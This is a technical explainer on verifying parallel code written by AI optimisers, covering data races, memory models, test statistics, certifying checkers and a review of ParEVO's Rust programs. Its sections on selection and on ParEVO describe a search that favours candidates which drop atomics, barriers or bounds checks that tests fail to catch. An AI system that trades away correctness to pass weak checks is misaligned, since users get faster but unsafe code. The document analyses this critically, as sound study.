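# Checking AI-written parallel code: tests, sanitisers, race detectors and formal proof

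## How parallel programs fail, and what "correct" can mean

A parallel program divides its work among several threads, each running its own sequence of instructions at the same time as the others. The threads usually share one memory, so a value that one thread writes can change what another reads next. Graphics processors (GPUs) run many thousands of threads at once, all executing the same function, called a kernel. AI systems now write and speed up code of this kind, and people usually accept a new version if its output matches a reference program's on some test runs. How far those tests can be trusted depends on how parallel code fails, and it can fail in several ways that sequential code cannot.

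### Interleavings and order

Suppose two threads each add one to a shared counter that starts at zero. The addition takes three steps: read the counter, add one, write the result back. If both threads read before either writes, both write 1, and one increment is lost.

An interleaving, or schedule, is one order in which the steps of several threads can run. Two threads of two steps each have six interleavings, and two threads of ten steps each have 184,756. Which one occurs depends on the operating system, the hardware and chance, so a program can return the right count a million times and then return a wrong one.

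Programmers rule out bad interleavings in several ways. A lock (or mutex) is an object that only one thread can hold at a time. A thread takes the lock before touching the counter, and any other thread that tries to take it waits. Locks can cause deadlock, in which two threads each hold a lock that the other is waiting for. A barrier is a point in the program that no thread passes until all of them have reached it. An atomic operation is a memory operation that appears indivisible to other threads, and the language allows it to run concurrently with other atomic operations on the same location. An atomic increment does the read, the addition and the write as one step, so neither increment is lost.

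All of these establish a partial order on the program's operations, called happens-before. Within one thread, earlier operations happen before later ones. Between threads, the order arises only at specific points, which Mara Bos lists for Rust in the chapter *Memory Ordering*: starting a thread, waiting for it to finish, unlocking a mutex that another thread then locks, and an atomic "acquire" load reading the value that an atomic "release" store wrote. The order is transitive, so if A happens before B and B happens before C, then A happens before C.

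In one of Bos's examples, a thread stores 123 in a variable and then sets a flag with a release store. The main thread repeats an acquire load of the flag until it is set, then reads the variable and must get 123. If every operation is "relaxed", the weakest kind of atomic operation, the main thread may see the flag set and still read zero from the variable. An operation does not "happen before" another just because it runs earlier in clock time; something in the program must also order the two.

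### Data races and race conditions

A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes, at least one of the accesses is not atomic, and neither access happens before the other. This is in substance the definition in the C++ working draft, under *Data races*, and Rust's *Module atomic* adopts the same rules with small differences. (Rust lets an atomic read and an ordinary read of one location run side by side, for instance, while C++ forbids the mixture.)

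A race condition is a broader category than a data race and covers any fault in which the result depends on thread timing. Many bugs are both, but John Regehr points out in *Race Condition vs. Data Race* that each can occur without the other. His example is a function that moves money between bank accounts by checking the balance and then making the transfer. Suppose the account holds 100 and two threads each try to move 80 out of it. Even if every read and update is atomic, so that there is no data race, both threads can pass the check before either withdraws, leaving the account at −60.

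In the reverse case, two threads each execute the plain assignment `updated = true`. Every interleaving leaves `updated` true, so timing cannot change the result. But the two writes are a data race, because they are unordered and neither is atomic.

The meaning of "data race" has changed. Netzer and Miller (1992) used the term for a race that breaks up a section of code meant to run as a unit. By that definition, the bank transfer would contain a data race.

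### Undefined behaviour

In C++ and Rust, any data race is undefined behaviour, an error after which the language guarantees nothing about the program. This applies even to races like the double assignment, which look harmless and which programmers sometimes call benign. According to Rust's *Behavior considered undefined*, undefined behaviour affects the entire program, including code in other languages that the program calls.

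The trouble comes largely from compilers, which optimise on the assumption that data races do not occur. Russ Cox gives a small example in *Hardware Memory Models* (2021). One thread sets `x` to 1 and then `done` to 1, while the other loops until `done` is nonzero and then prints `x`. Standard optimisations can make this program print 0 or loop forever. It can loop forever because nothing inside the loop changes `done`, so the compiled code may read `done` only once, before the loop starts.

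In *Why Undefined Semantics for C++ Data Races?*, Hans Boehm defended the proposed C++ rule that a program with a data race has undefined behaviour. He argued that this was acceptable in C++ because, unlike Java, it did not have to protect against untrusted code exploiting the undefined behaviour. The rule allows faster code because compilers can keep most of the transformations they apply to single-threaded code, since any program that could expose them already contains a race.

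### Results that no interleaving produces

Reasoning about the counter by listing interleavings rests on an assumption that Leslie Lamport named sequential consistency in 1979. It holds if every result is one that some single ordering of all the threads' operations could produce, with each thread's own operations in program order. Modern processors do not satisfy it. The standard demonstration, known as store buffering, takes two variables that start at zero and two threads of two steps each:

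| Thread 0 | Thread 1 |
|---|---|
| `x = 1` | `y = 1` |
| `r0 = y` | `r1 = x` |

In any interleaving, one of the two writes comes first, and the other thread's read comes after it and returns 1. At least one of `r0` and `r1` must therefore end as 1, so the six interleavings yield only three outcomes, none of them 0/0.

Sewell and Flur (2026), in *Relaxed Memory*, report how often both reads returned zero on real chips. On an x86 processor, it happened 14 times in a million runs. On the Arm-based chip of an iPhone 7, it happened about 7.1 million times in 1.2 billion runs. The permitted outcome 1/1 occurred 36,566 times on that phone, so the "impossible" result was nearly 200 times as common.

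*x86-TSO*, by Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues, models each x86 hardware thread as having a queue of pending writes, so that the thread need not wait for memory. Thread 0 puts `x = 1` in its queue, and thread 1 puts `y = 1` in its own. Each then reads the other's variable from main memory before the queues empty, so both reads return zero. A fence instruction between each thread's write and read prevents this by forcing the queue to empty first. *Hardware Memory Models* recounts how the developers of the Plan 9 operating system ran into the double-zero result in 1997, in synchronisation code that assumed it could not occur.

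In C++ and Rust, if the four accesses are relaxed atomics, the program has no data race and 0/0 is a legal result. Release and acquire ordering also allow 0/0; only the strongest ordering, sequential consistency, rules it out. If the accesses are plain, the program has a data race, so the language defines no result for it.

The C++ draft guarantees that a program that prevents all data races using only locks and sequentially consistent atomics behaves as if its threads were simply interleaved. A person or tool checking such a program can therefore consider only the possible interleavings. The guarantee does not extend to programs that use relaxed atomics, even if they have no data races.

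### Memory safety

Memory safety means that every access stays within a live object that the program is allowed to use. An access can violate this by going out of bounds, such as past the end of an array, or by using memory that the program has already freed. Rust's definition of a dangling pointer covers both errors, because a pointer dangles unless all the bytes it points to belong to the same live allocation.

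A race condition can break memory safety without a data race. Rust's *Data Races and Race Conditions* gives an example with a four-element array and an atomic index that starts at zero. One thread adds 10 to the index. The other checks that the index is below four, then loads it again and reads the array at that position without another check. If the addition happens between the two loads, the second thread reads position 10, which is outside the array. Every access to the index is atomic, so even a perfect data-race detector would report nothing.

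### Breadth-first search on five vertices

Graph algorithms bring these faults together in a few lines. Breadth-first search (BFS) labels every vertex of a graph with the smallest number of edges that lead to it from a chosen source. Programs often store the graph in compressed sparse row (CSR) format, which consists of two arrays. The first lists the neighbours of vertex 0, then those of vertex 1, and so on. The second gives the position at which each vertex's list begins, plus one extra entry for the total length. For five vertices and the edges 0→1, 0→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 3→4, the arrays are:

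```
edges = [1, 2, 3, 4, 4]
start = [0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5]
```

Vertex 0's neighbours occupy positions 0 and 1 of `edges`. Vertex 4 has none, so its list begins and ends at 5.

Liu, Azami and colleagues (2024), in *Indigo3*, describe a parallel BFS that GPU programmers often use. It sweeps over all vertices at once and repeats until no distance changes. Written for these arrays, with `INF` a number larger than any distance, it comes to ten lines:

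```
 1  for every vertex v:  dist[v] = INF
 2  dist[source] = 0;  updated = true
 3  while updated:
 4      updated = false
 5      for every vertex v, in parallel:
 6          for k = start[v] up to start[v+1] - 1:
 7              n = edges[k]
 8              if dist[n] > dist[v] + 1:
 9                  dist[n] = dist[v] + 1
10                  updated = true
```

Each pass ends at a barrier, so line 3 runs again only when every thread has finished. If the source is vertex 0 and each pass uses only the distances from the previous pass, the first pass sets vertices 1 and 2 to distance 1. The second sets vertices 3 and 4 to distance 2, and the third changes nothing. The program is irregular, meaning that its control flow and memory accesses depend on the input. Here, the graph determines how often line 7 runs and which element line 9 writes, so neither can be worked out from the code alone.

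An out-of-bounds read can occur on lines 6 and 7. Line 6 reads `start[v+1]`, which for vertex 4 is the sixth entry, so a program that allocated only five entries reads past the end of the array. If the programmer forgets the "- 1" on line 6, the thread for vertex 3 goes on to read `edges[5]` on line 7, one place past the end. The value there becomes `n`, and lines 8 and 9 may then read and write some distant address. For vertex 0, the same mistake causes a wrong answer but no memory error, because the thread reads `edges[2]`, which is inside the array but belongs to vertex 1, and BFS reports vertex 3 at distance 1. Liu and colleagues warn in particular about vertices with no neighbours. Code that fetches a vertex's first neighbour before checking that it has one will read `edges[5]` for vertex 4.

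Data races can occur on lines 8, 9 and 10. Vertices 2 and 3 both have an edge to vertex 4, so their threads may read and write `dist[4]` without synchronisation. The read of `dist[v]` can also race, because another thread may be lowering that distance at the same time. The race on line 10 is the double assignment described earlier.

This may matter little in a test. In this example, each load and store is atomic, but the comparison on line 8 and the write on line 9 remain separate steps. In the second pass, the thread for vertex 1 sets `dist[3]` to 2. The thread for vertex 3 reads that value, finds `dist[4]` infinite and prepares to write 3. Before it does, the thread for vertex 2 writes the correct value, 2, to `dist[4]`, and the thread for vertex 3 then overwrites it with 3.

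The final output is still correct. `updated` is true, so another pass begins, and the thread for vertex 2 finds 3 and writes 2 again. A distance can rise in the middle of a pass, but every thread writes a smaller value than the one it has just read, so no distance ends a pass higher than it began. Liu and colleagues accept the style as valid because it tolerates these temporary increases. Replacing the atomic loads and stores with plain ones barely changes the source, and the program may well pass the same tests, but its behaviour becomes undefined. Liu and colleagues note that vertex 4 could then end up with an arbitrary value that neither thread computed.

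An atomic minimum compares and writes in one step, which prevents the mid-pass setback. But it tends to be slower and to limit parallelism, so anyone optimising for speed has a reason to remove it.

### Five properties that come apart

"Correct" can mean any of several things for this program.

| Property | What it demands of BFS | A version that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Every index into `start`, `edges` and `dist` stays inside a live array | Line 6 without the "- 1" |
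| Race freedom | No data race on `dist` or `updated` | Lines 8 to 10 with plain loads and stores |
| Termination | The loop on line 3 ends for every graph | Line 4 missing |
| Deterministic output | The same graph and source give the same output on every run | One that also outputs which neighbour reached each vertex first |
| Correct output | `dist[v]` is the least number of edges from the source to `v`, or `INF` if no path exists | Line 2 with `dist[source] = 1` |

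A precise statement like the one in the last row is a specification. It also needs a clause defining valid inputs, which requires that the entries of `start` never decrease, the last one equals the length of `edges`, and every entry of `edges` names an existing vertex. Without that clause, even memory safety isn't guaranteed, because a malformed graph can make line 8 access memory out of bounds. An oracle is the procedure that decides whether a given output is correct. In practice, it often compares the output with that of a trusted serial program.

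Having some of these properties is little evidence that a program has the rest. A program in which each thread writes zero into its own `dist[v]` and stops is memory-safe, race-free, terminating and deterministic, but it doesn't compute the distances. A program with deterministic output can also run differently each time. The number of passes in the ten-line program can vary, because a thread may or may not read a distance that another thread wrote in the same pass. Liu and colleagues also describe a variant that reads from one array and writes to another, and it always takes the same number of passes on a given graph.

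The other rows also depend on the first two. In C++, or in Rust code that opts out of the compiler's checks, an out-of-bounds access or a data race is undefined behaviour, so nothing is guaranteed about the program's termination, determinism or output. Any argument that BFS computes the right distances therefore assumes memory safety and race freedom, even if those assumptions are unstated.

### What a tool's verdict is worth

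Tools that look for these faults make two sorts of mistake. A false positive is a report of an error that cannot occur. A false negative is a real error that the tool misses. A tool is sound for a property if it never passes a program that violates the property, given the tool's stated assumptions; in other words, it has no false negatives. Soundness alone is cheap, since a tool that rejected every program would have it. (Rust programmers use the same word for a library: its unchecked code is sound if no safe caller can trigger undefined behaviour through it.)

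A dynamic tool observes the program as it runs. Liu and colleagues explain that such tools typically produce no false positives, because what they report did happen, but they catch only what occurs in the observed run. On a graph with two vertices and the single edge 0→1, with vertex 0 as the source, only one thread reaches line 8, and no other thread touches `dist` or `updated` during the pass. No race exists on that graph, so even a flawless dynamic detector would find nothing wrong with the plain-access version of BFS, although the same code does have a race on the five-vertex graph.

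A static tool examines the code without running it and considers every behaviour it cannot rule out, including some that are impossible, so it typically errs by reporting problems that cannot occur. For example, if thread `i` in a loop writes to `out[p[i]]` and the array `p` contains each position exactly once, no two threads write to the same place, but a tool that cannot establish this fact about `p` has to report a possible race. BFS has many such indirect accesses. The number of combinations to consider can also grow so fast on irregular code that static analysis becomes very slow, and one common remedy is to limit the search. The limit then becomes part of the stated assumptions. A tool that explores every schedule of two threads on every graph of four vertices may be sound within those bounds, but its verdict does not extend to a third thread or a fifth vertex.

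## What a passed test shows about a parallel program

Each test run of a parallel program covers one input and one interleaving. A correct output shows that the program handled that input under that interleaving, but not that it would handle other inputs or interleavings correctly.

### Counting what a test leaves out

Suppose n threads each execute k steps. There are (nk)! ways to put nk steps in a row, but each thread must take its own k steps in program order, so only one in k! arrangements of each thread's steps is possible. The number of interleavings is therefore

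(nk)! / (k!)^n

Three threads of ten steps each can interleave in 30!/(10!)^3 ways, or about 5.6 trillion. A machine that tried a million interleavings every second would need 64 days to try them all. *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Bindal, Bansal and Lal, 2012) gives a figure of around 10^59 for two threads of a hundred steps each. The number of possible inputs multiplies this further. If the input is a directed graph with five vertices, it can have up to 20 edges, leaving out self-loops and duplicates, so there are 2^20 possible graphs, or about a million. With ten vertices there are about 10^27.

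The raw count overstates how many different things can happen, though, because many interleavings are equivalent. Two interleavings are equivalent if you can turn one into the other by swapping neighbouring steps that don't affect each other, such as writes to different variables. In the previous section's example, two threads each read a counter, add one and write it back. Their 20 interleavings fall into only four classes of equivalent interleavings. If three threads of ten steps each share no data, the 5.6 trillion interleavings form a single class, and one run covers them all. But a tester rarely knows the number of classes, and estimating it is a research problem. Balasubramanian, Khoshechin Jorshari and colleagues (2025) study it in *State Space Estimation for DPOR-based Model Checkers*, partly to find out what fraction of the possibilities a search has covered.

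The number of interleavings also doesn't show how likely each one is. The counter program loses an increment in 18 of its 20 interleavings, and gets the right answer only if one thread finishes before the other starts. How often it fails in practice depends on timing. *You Don’t Know Jack About Shared Variables or Memory Models* mentions real code of this kind, with two threads and no lock, that routinely missed about half the counts, which almost any test would catch. The same article describes a thread that stores some data and then sets a flag, on a processor that can make the two stores visible to other threads in the wrong order. That fault is infrequent and "may well be missed during testing". The useful quantity is therefore the failure rate per run, which repeated runs can put a limit on.

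### What clean runs rule out

Let p be the probability that a program fails on a given run. If the runs are independent, the probability that N of them all succeed is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which N clean runs would still happen one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For five clean runs, the limit is 45%. In other words, a program that fails on almost half its runs still has a 5% chance of passing all five. (Five is the number of stress runs that ParEVO, an AI system for writing and speeding up parallel code, uses.) The limit falls slowly as the runs add up:

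| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

Beyond the first few rows, the limit is close to 3/N. Getting it below 1% takes 299 clean runs. After 1,000 clean runs, a function called a million times a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day.

Five clean runs don't rule out a 45% failure rate, but they don't make it probable either. To say how likely a fault is, we also need an estimate from before the test. Suppose that one program in five has a fault that shows up in 1% of runs, and the rest are correct. Among the programs that pass five runs, 19.2% have the fault, compared with 20% before the test, so we learn almost nothing from the test about faults this rare.

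### Why a thousand runs can count as one

The formula assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble the program's runs in actual use. Repeated runs on one machine satisfy neither assumption very well. They share a compiled binary, a processor, a number of cores, an operating system and often an input. The program usually starts its threads in the same order each time, and threads with the same work tend to keep the same relative positions from one run to the next.

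Suppose a fault appears on every run on one machine in ten, and never on the other nine. A tester who picks one machine at random has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, however many times they run the test. After 1,000 clean runs, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the failure rate, but the rate across all machines is 10%. For this fault, the 1,000 runs amount to a single sample. Real programs lie somewhere between this case and fully independent runs, and the test results alone don't show where.

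The store-buffering measurements from the previous section give a more realistic example. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer whenever both reads return zero. At the measured rates, it would have a 98.6% chance of passing all 1,000 runs on the x86 machine and a 0.3% chance on the iPhone.

A faulty program can also pass a test because of the input. In *Indigo3*, Liu and colleagues point out that a faulty irregular program runs correctly if the input keeps it from reaching the faulty code or does not trigger the problematic memory access. Repeating the test with such an input, like the two-vertex graph for BFS, will not reveal the bug.

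Testers can vary their runs by changing the machine, the number of threads, the background load and the graphs. Unlike an ordinary operating system, some tools choose the schedule at random in a way that guarantees a minimum chance of triggering certain kinds of bug.

### Keeping the fastest version that passes

An AI optimiser typically produces many candidate programs, discards those that fail the tests and keeps the fastest of the rest. A pass is then weaker evidence of correctness than for a single program, because this selection can favour faults that the tests miss.

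A candidate that fails in 1% of runs passes five runs with probability 0.99^5, or about 95%. Suppose a search tests 100 candidates this way and picks the fastest that passes. Eighty are correct. In the other 20, the optimiser has removed an atomic operation, a barrier or a bounds check, so each is faster than every correct candidate but fails in 1% of runs. About 19 of the 20 will pass. Four fifths of the candidates that pass are still correct, so a random pick would probably be fine. But the search will almost certainly pick a faulty one, because a correct candidate can win only if all 20 faulty ones fail the test.

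The result hardly changes if the faults are much easier to see:

| Failure rate per run | Chance that one faulty candidate passes five runs | Chance that at least one of 20 passes and wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 17% | 97% |
| 50% | 3% | 47% |

More runs catch more faulty candidates, but they can still miss rare failures. With 1,000 runs per candidate, the chance that any of the 20 candidates with a 1% failure rate passes every run is less than one in a thousand. A candidate that fails once in 100,000 runs would still pass all 1,000 runs 99% of the time. If the pool contains fast candidates with failures that rare, the search will now select one of them.

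The example depends heavily on the link between speed and faults. If the faulty candidates were no faster than the others on average, the winner would be faulty only about 19% of the time, roughly their share of the survivors. There is reason to expect some link, since synchronisation and bounds checks take time, but it doesn't always hold. *Performance Impact of Removing Data Races from GPU Graph Analytics Programs*, by Liu, VanAusdal and Burtscher, reports that removing the races slowed some programs and sped up one. The link doesn't have to hold for every candidate to affect the result, though. If only one of the 100 is faulty and it happens to be the fastest, it wins 95% of the time.

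### "Benign" races

A programmer might answer that some of these candidates aren't faulty, and that the version without the atomic operation passes its tests because its data race is benign, meaning it cannot affect the result.

Oracle's documentation treats one such race as acceptable. Several threads may set a flag called `is_bad` to one while others read it. According to the documentation, programmers can safely assume that each store is atomic on current hardware, so a reader sees either zero or one. A thread that reads the flag too early just stays in its loop longer than necessary. The `updated` flag in BFS follows nearly the same pattern. Races like these are common in fast code. Liu and colleagues examined six of the fastest GPU graph programs and found data races in five.

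The word "benign" also has a less contentious use. *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 ("Search") and 2 ("Shortest Path")* (Bader, Berry and colleagues, 2010), the specification of a standard benchmark for graph searches, allows a "benign" race condition in breadth-first search. Two vertices may compete to become the recorded parent of a third, and either result is acceptable as long as the final tree is correct. If the program uses atomic operations for this, it has no data race and its behaviour is well defined, so the dispute is about plain accesses.

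Hans Boehm argued against the defence in *How to Miscompile Programs with "Benign" Data Races* (2011). According to a summary on Mozilla's blog, he argued that one can correctly judge a race to be harmless in machine code, but almost never in C or C++ source. Someone who inspects or tests the compiled program and finds nothing wrong has learned only about one compiler's output. A different compiler, or the next version of the same one, may produce different instructions.

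Boehm's *Why Undefined Semantics for C++ Data Races?* works through an example, in which `x` is shared and `i` belongs to one thread:

```
i = x;
if (i < 2) {
    ...  a long computation that does not change i or x ...
    switch (i) {
        case 0:  ...
        case 1:  ...
        default: ...
    }
}
```

The race on `x` looks harmless, because the code copies the value once, checks the copy and then uses only the copy. But two ordinary optimisations defeat this:

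1. The long computation needs the processor's registers, so the compiler doesn't keep `i` in one. Since `i` and `x` were equal and this thread has changed neither, the compiled code reads `x` again when it needs `i`.
2. Inside the `if`, `i` can only be 0 or 1. The compiler therefore leaves out the range check on the switch's branch table, which lists the address of the code for each case.

If another thread sets `x` to 5 during the long computation, the program looks up entry 5 in a table that has only entries 0 and 1. It then jumps to whatever address it finds there. Both optimisations are correct for a program without data races.

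Boehm conceded that it was difficult to get existing compilers to do this. The example therefore shows what the language permits, but not how often it happens. Boehm argued that compiler writers would refuse to rule it out, because they would have to redesign their optimisers.

Real compilers do make changes that can affect only racy programs. A page from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris shows machine code from gcc in which the optimiser has added a store to a global variable. The store writes back the value the variable already held, so it has no effect in a race-free program. If another thread changed the variable between the load and the added store, however, that change would be lost. Such a store to `updated` could erase another thread's `true`, and BFS might stop before its distances were final. In slides for a 2012 talk, *Nondeterminism is Unavoidable, but Data Races are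 Pure Evil*, Boehm warned that "even redundant writes can fail", and the flag defence relies on redundant writes being safe.

Later passes of BFS also repair distances that a race has left too high, but they cannot repair one that is too low. The Mozilla post cites Dmitri Vyukov's warning that a compiler may briefly use a variable's storage to hold an unrelated value, which a racing thread can read. If the thread for vertex 2 read a stray 0 instead of that vertex's distance of 1, it would write 1 to `dist[4]`, and no later pass would raise this to the correct value of 2.

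Relaxed atomic operations remove the undefined behaviour while still letting threads access the same data at the same time. On x86 processors, they may run as fast as a benign race, whose only advantage would then be slightly shorter source code. According to Boehm's slides, if the racy version works at all, a compiler can probably generate the same code for the atomic one.

### Checking every answer

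The best response to all this is to check the program's outputs rather than the program itself. A tester has to worry about the runs after the test because nobody will examine their outputs. For many graph problems, though, a short piece of code can verify the output of every run.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys this approach. A certifying algorithm returns its output with a witness, extra information that makes the output easy to verify. A separate program, the checker, examines the witness. For example, a program that decides whether a graph can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour can return either such a colouring or a cycle with an odd number of edges, which makes one impossible. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for connected components, minimum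 spanning trees and shortest paths, but they say many problems have no known certifying algorithm.

BFS distances hardly need a witness. On a valid graph, `dist` is correct if it meets three conditions:

1. The source has distance 0.
2. For every edge u→v where `dist[u]` is finite, `dist[v]` is at most `dist[u] + 1`.
3. Every vertex v with a finite distance, other than the source, has an incoming edge u→v for which `dist[v]` equals `dist[u] + 1`.

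The first two conditions ensure that no distance is too high. Along a shortest path from the source to v, `dist` starts at 0 and rises by at most 1 with each edge, so `dist[v]` is at most the number of edges on the path. Every vertex that the source can reach therefore has a finite distance.

The third condition ensures that no distance is too low. From any vertex v with a finite distance, we can repeatedly step back along the edge that the condition requires. Each step lowers the distance by exactly 1, so the walk never visits a vertex twice and must stop. It can stop only at the source, where the distance is 0. The walk therefore traces a real path of exactly `dist[v]` edges, so the shortest path cannot be longer than that. A vertex with no path from the source must have the distance `INF`, since a finite value would imply a path.

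On the five-vertex graph, the correct distances are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. If a stale write left vertex 4 with a distance of 3, the edge 2→4 would violate the second condition. If vertex 4 had a stray value of 1 instead, neither of its incoming edges would satisfy the third condition. The program that sets every distance to zero passes the first two conditions and fails the third.

The check takes time proportional to the number of vertices plus edges. One pass over the edges tests the second condition and marks each vertex v for which it finds an edge satisfying the third. A pass over the vertices then confirms that every vertex that needs a mark has one. A serial BFS has the same growth rate, but the checker is easier to get right than the parallel search and easy to split among threads, because it consists of two simple loops that can process the edges in any order.

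Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* went further by proving a checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The checker handles the more general problem in which edges have lengths of zero or more. The search must also return a tree of shortest paths, including each vertex's depth in the tree. Without the depths, a cycle of zero-length edges could satisfy the third condition even though it doesn't lead back to the source. This can't happen in BFS, where every edge has length 1. The checker and its proof come to about 450 lines, but Rizkallah wrote the checker in Simpl, a language for use inside the proof system, and left a C version for later.

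A proof is worth having even for a program this simple. The Graph 500 specification requires a check of the tree of parents against five rules after each of its 64 searches. The sample checking routine printed in the specification never tests the rule that an edge of the graph must join each vertex to its parent. It would accept an answer that names the source as the parent of every reachable vertex, however far away. SPEC's *854.graph500 s* benchmark still relies on this kind of check, running BFS from 64 starting points and verifying each tree against a set of rules.

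A program that checks each answer can fall back on a trusted serial version when the check fails. Suppose a fast candidate fails in 1% of runs and the serial version takes ten times as long. The fallback then adds about 10% to the average running time, and the user never receives a wrong answer. The search for the fastest candidate can still pick a faulty one, but its faults only slow the program down.

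That holds only for faults that show up in the output, and not all do. A program that hangs leaves no answer to check. A time limit can end the run, but it doesn't show whether the program was stuck or just slow. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the next run will be correct, because the check establishes what Rizkallah calls instance correctness, which is separate from the correctness of the program.

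Memory errors are the most serious errors that the checker can miss. An out-of-bounds read can expose private data even when every distance is right. A stray write can damage other parts of the program. It can also alter the graph, and the checker may then approve distances that are correct for the altered graph. If the search and the checker run in the same process, undefined behaviour in the search also removes any guarantee about the checker. Running the checker in a separate process, with its own copy of the graph, protects its verdict but not the other data that the search can reach.

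## What AI optimisers have accepted as correct

ParEVO, the system behind the five stress runs in the previous section, uses language models to write and speed up parallel programs for irregular data such as graphs. *ParEVO* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system selects programs. The paper also prints several of the selected programs next to the expert-written versions, so readers can compare what the search changed with what its tests could have detected.

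### How ParEVO picks a winner

The search starts from a working program or from a description of the problem alone. A language model writes new versions, and the system compiles, tests and times each one. A candidate x then receives a fitness score:

- f(x) = 0 if x fails to compile or fails a test
- f(x) = 1 / (T(x) + ε) if x passes

Here, T(x) is the running time and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The system also runs each candidate five times on inputs of about ten million vertices. A candidate scores zero if it times out or its outputs differ between those runs.

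For each new round, ParEVO gives the language model the three fastest candidates to work from, plus five from an archive that preserves variety. The archive sorts programs by length and by how much their text differs from the others, and keeps only the fastest in each category. After the last round, ParEVO returns the program with the highest score. In a trial on programming contest problems, 30 rounds produced programs that were on average 2.2 times as fast as the first version that passed.

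This score counts correctness only as a pass or a fail. Among candidates that pass, faster code always scores higher, so deleting a safety check raises the score if the check takes time to run and no test triggers it.

The large inputs make races easier to catch. Suppose each vertex independently gives a race a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the output. On a graph of a thousand vertices, about one run in a thousand would fail. On ten million vertices, 99.995% of runs would fail, so the first run would almost always expose the fault. But if the chance is one in a billion per vertex, only 1% of runs on the larger graph would fail, and five runs would usually miss the race. The ParEVO paper's claim that these runs force hidden concurrency bugs to show themselves is therefore too strong. Large graphs also do nothing to expose a fault that needs an unusual graph or one that leaves the output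 correct.

A race detector would look for some of these faults directly, but descriptions of ParEVO differ on whether the search uses one. An early abstract listed compilers, dynamic race detectors and profilers as sources of feedback. The *ParEVO* abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) mentions only compilers and profilers, and the description of the search names compilers and stress tests. A race detector may therefore never have examined the winning programs.

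### What changed in the winning programs

The table compares four of ParEVO's Rust programs with expert-written versions, using each program's best result across the test inputs. All times are for 32 threads.

| Program | Expert version | ParEVO version | Speed relative to expert version | ParEVO version's speed relative to one thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal independent set | 0.319 s | 0.077 s | 4.1× | 0.938× |
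| Spanning forest | 0.116 s | 0.089 s | 1.3× | 15.5× |
| Minimum spanning forest | 0.420 s | 0.380 s | 1.1× | 13.9× |
| Maximal matching | 0.206 s | 0.193 s | 1.07× | 21.4× |

These programs all work in two steps. In the "reserve" step, the program checks whether each edge or vertex can go ahead, usually by claiming entries in a shared array for it. In the "commit" step, the program makes the changes for those that can.

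The minimum spanning forest program finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that keeps every connected part of a graph connected. The expert version already reads two of its data structures through raw pointers, which Rust does not check, but it uses ordinary indexing for the array of claims, so an index past the end stops the program with an error. ParEVO's version uses raw pointers for that array too, so the same index makes the program access memory outside the array, which is undefined behaviour.

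An edge that refers to a nonexistent vertex could produce such an index, unless the code that tracks which vertices are already joined stops the program first. The printed code omits that part. According to the note beside the code, the program assumes valid edge indices. The new version also drops some null-pointer checks, but this matters less because an address computed from a live array is in practice never null, so those checks could not have caught a bad index.

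Whether this is a fault depends on the specification. If it requires valid graphs, the program may satisfy it completely. But the function isn't declared unsafe. If safe code can build an edge list with an invalid vertex number, a safe caller may be able to trigger undefined behaviour, and the function is unsound, as Rust programmers use the term. Together, all the changes to this program cut its running time by about 10%. Calculated from these times, its fitness score rose from 2.38 to 2.63, but the score doesn't account for the lost protection. A single pass over the edges before the search could reject invalid ones, but would slow the program somewhat.

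The same kind of edit is harmless in the independent set program. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and it is maximal if no other vertex can be added. ParEVO's version again skips the bounds check when it looks up a neighbour's entry, but only after testing that the neighbour's number is smaller than the current vertex's. The current vertex is always inside the array, so the neighbour must be too. Both programs pass output tests on valid graphs, so someone has to read the code or prove something about it to tell the two edits apart.

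The independent set program also moved from plain bytes to relaxed atomic operations. The ParEVO paper calls the plain accesses in the expert version a data race. That may be wrong, because the program reads the entries in the reserve step and writes them in the commit step. If a barrier separates the steps, every read is ordered with respect to every write, and there is no race. Whether there is a barrier depends on the routine that runs the two steps, which isn't in the printed code. The atomic version has no data race on these entries, with or without a barrier.

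This program produced the 4.1-fold speed-up that Yang and colleagues present as a headline result, but it ran slower on 32 threads than on one, at 0.938 times its single-thread speed. The expert version reached only 1.116 times its single-thread speed. If the figures come from the same input, ParEVO's version was nearly five times as fast as the expert version on a single thread, so the improvement came from doing the work more efficiently.

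The search left a questionable practice in the matching program, which finds a set of edges that share no vertices. The program records the vertices it has already used in an array called `matched`. Both versions get the array's address from `as_ptr` and then write through it. Rust's documentation forbids writing through the pointer that `as_ptr` returns, or any pointer derived from it, except to data inside an `UnsafeCell`, a special wrapper for data that can change while shared. The program breaks this rule even on a single thread, although it may well behave as intended with current compilers. Rust provides `as_mut_ptr` for ordinary writes. The independent set program had the same defect until it switched to atomics.

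The search did change how the matching program reads the array. ParEVO's version uses a plain read through a raw pointer. This does not force a fresh memory access, although a comment in the code says it does, and the compiler may reuse a value it has already loaded. Threads will see each other's earlier writes anyway if there is a barrier between the reserve and commit steps. Without that barrier, the program has a data race, which the raw pointer does not fix.

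Some of the speed came from changes that give up no checks. ParEVO's breadth-first search switches between two methods. When few vertices are active, they "push" distances out to their neighbours. When many are active, each unvisited vertex "pulls" by looking for an active neighbour that leads to it. According to Yang and colleagues, the expert version did not use this technique, though it was already known from the graph system Ligra. The pull method assumes that a second copy of the graph, with every edge reversed, is correct, and an error in that copy could give wrong distances.

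The spanning forest program shows how a benchmark can influence a design. It keeps its large array of claims between calls, which avoids allocating the memory again. This helps in a benchmark that times several rounds on the same graph, but not when a user calls the function only once.

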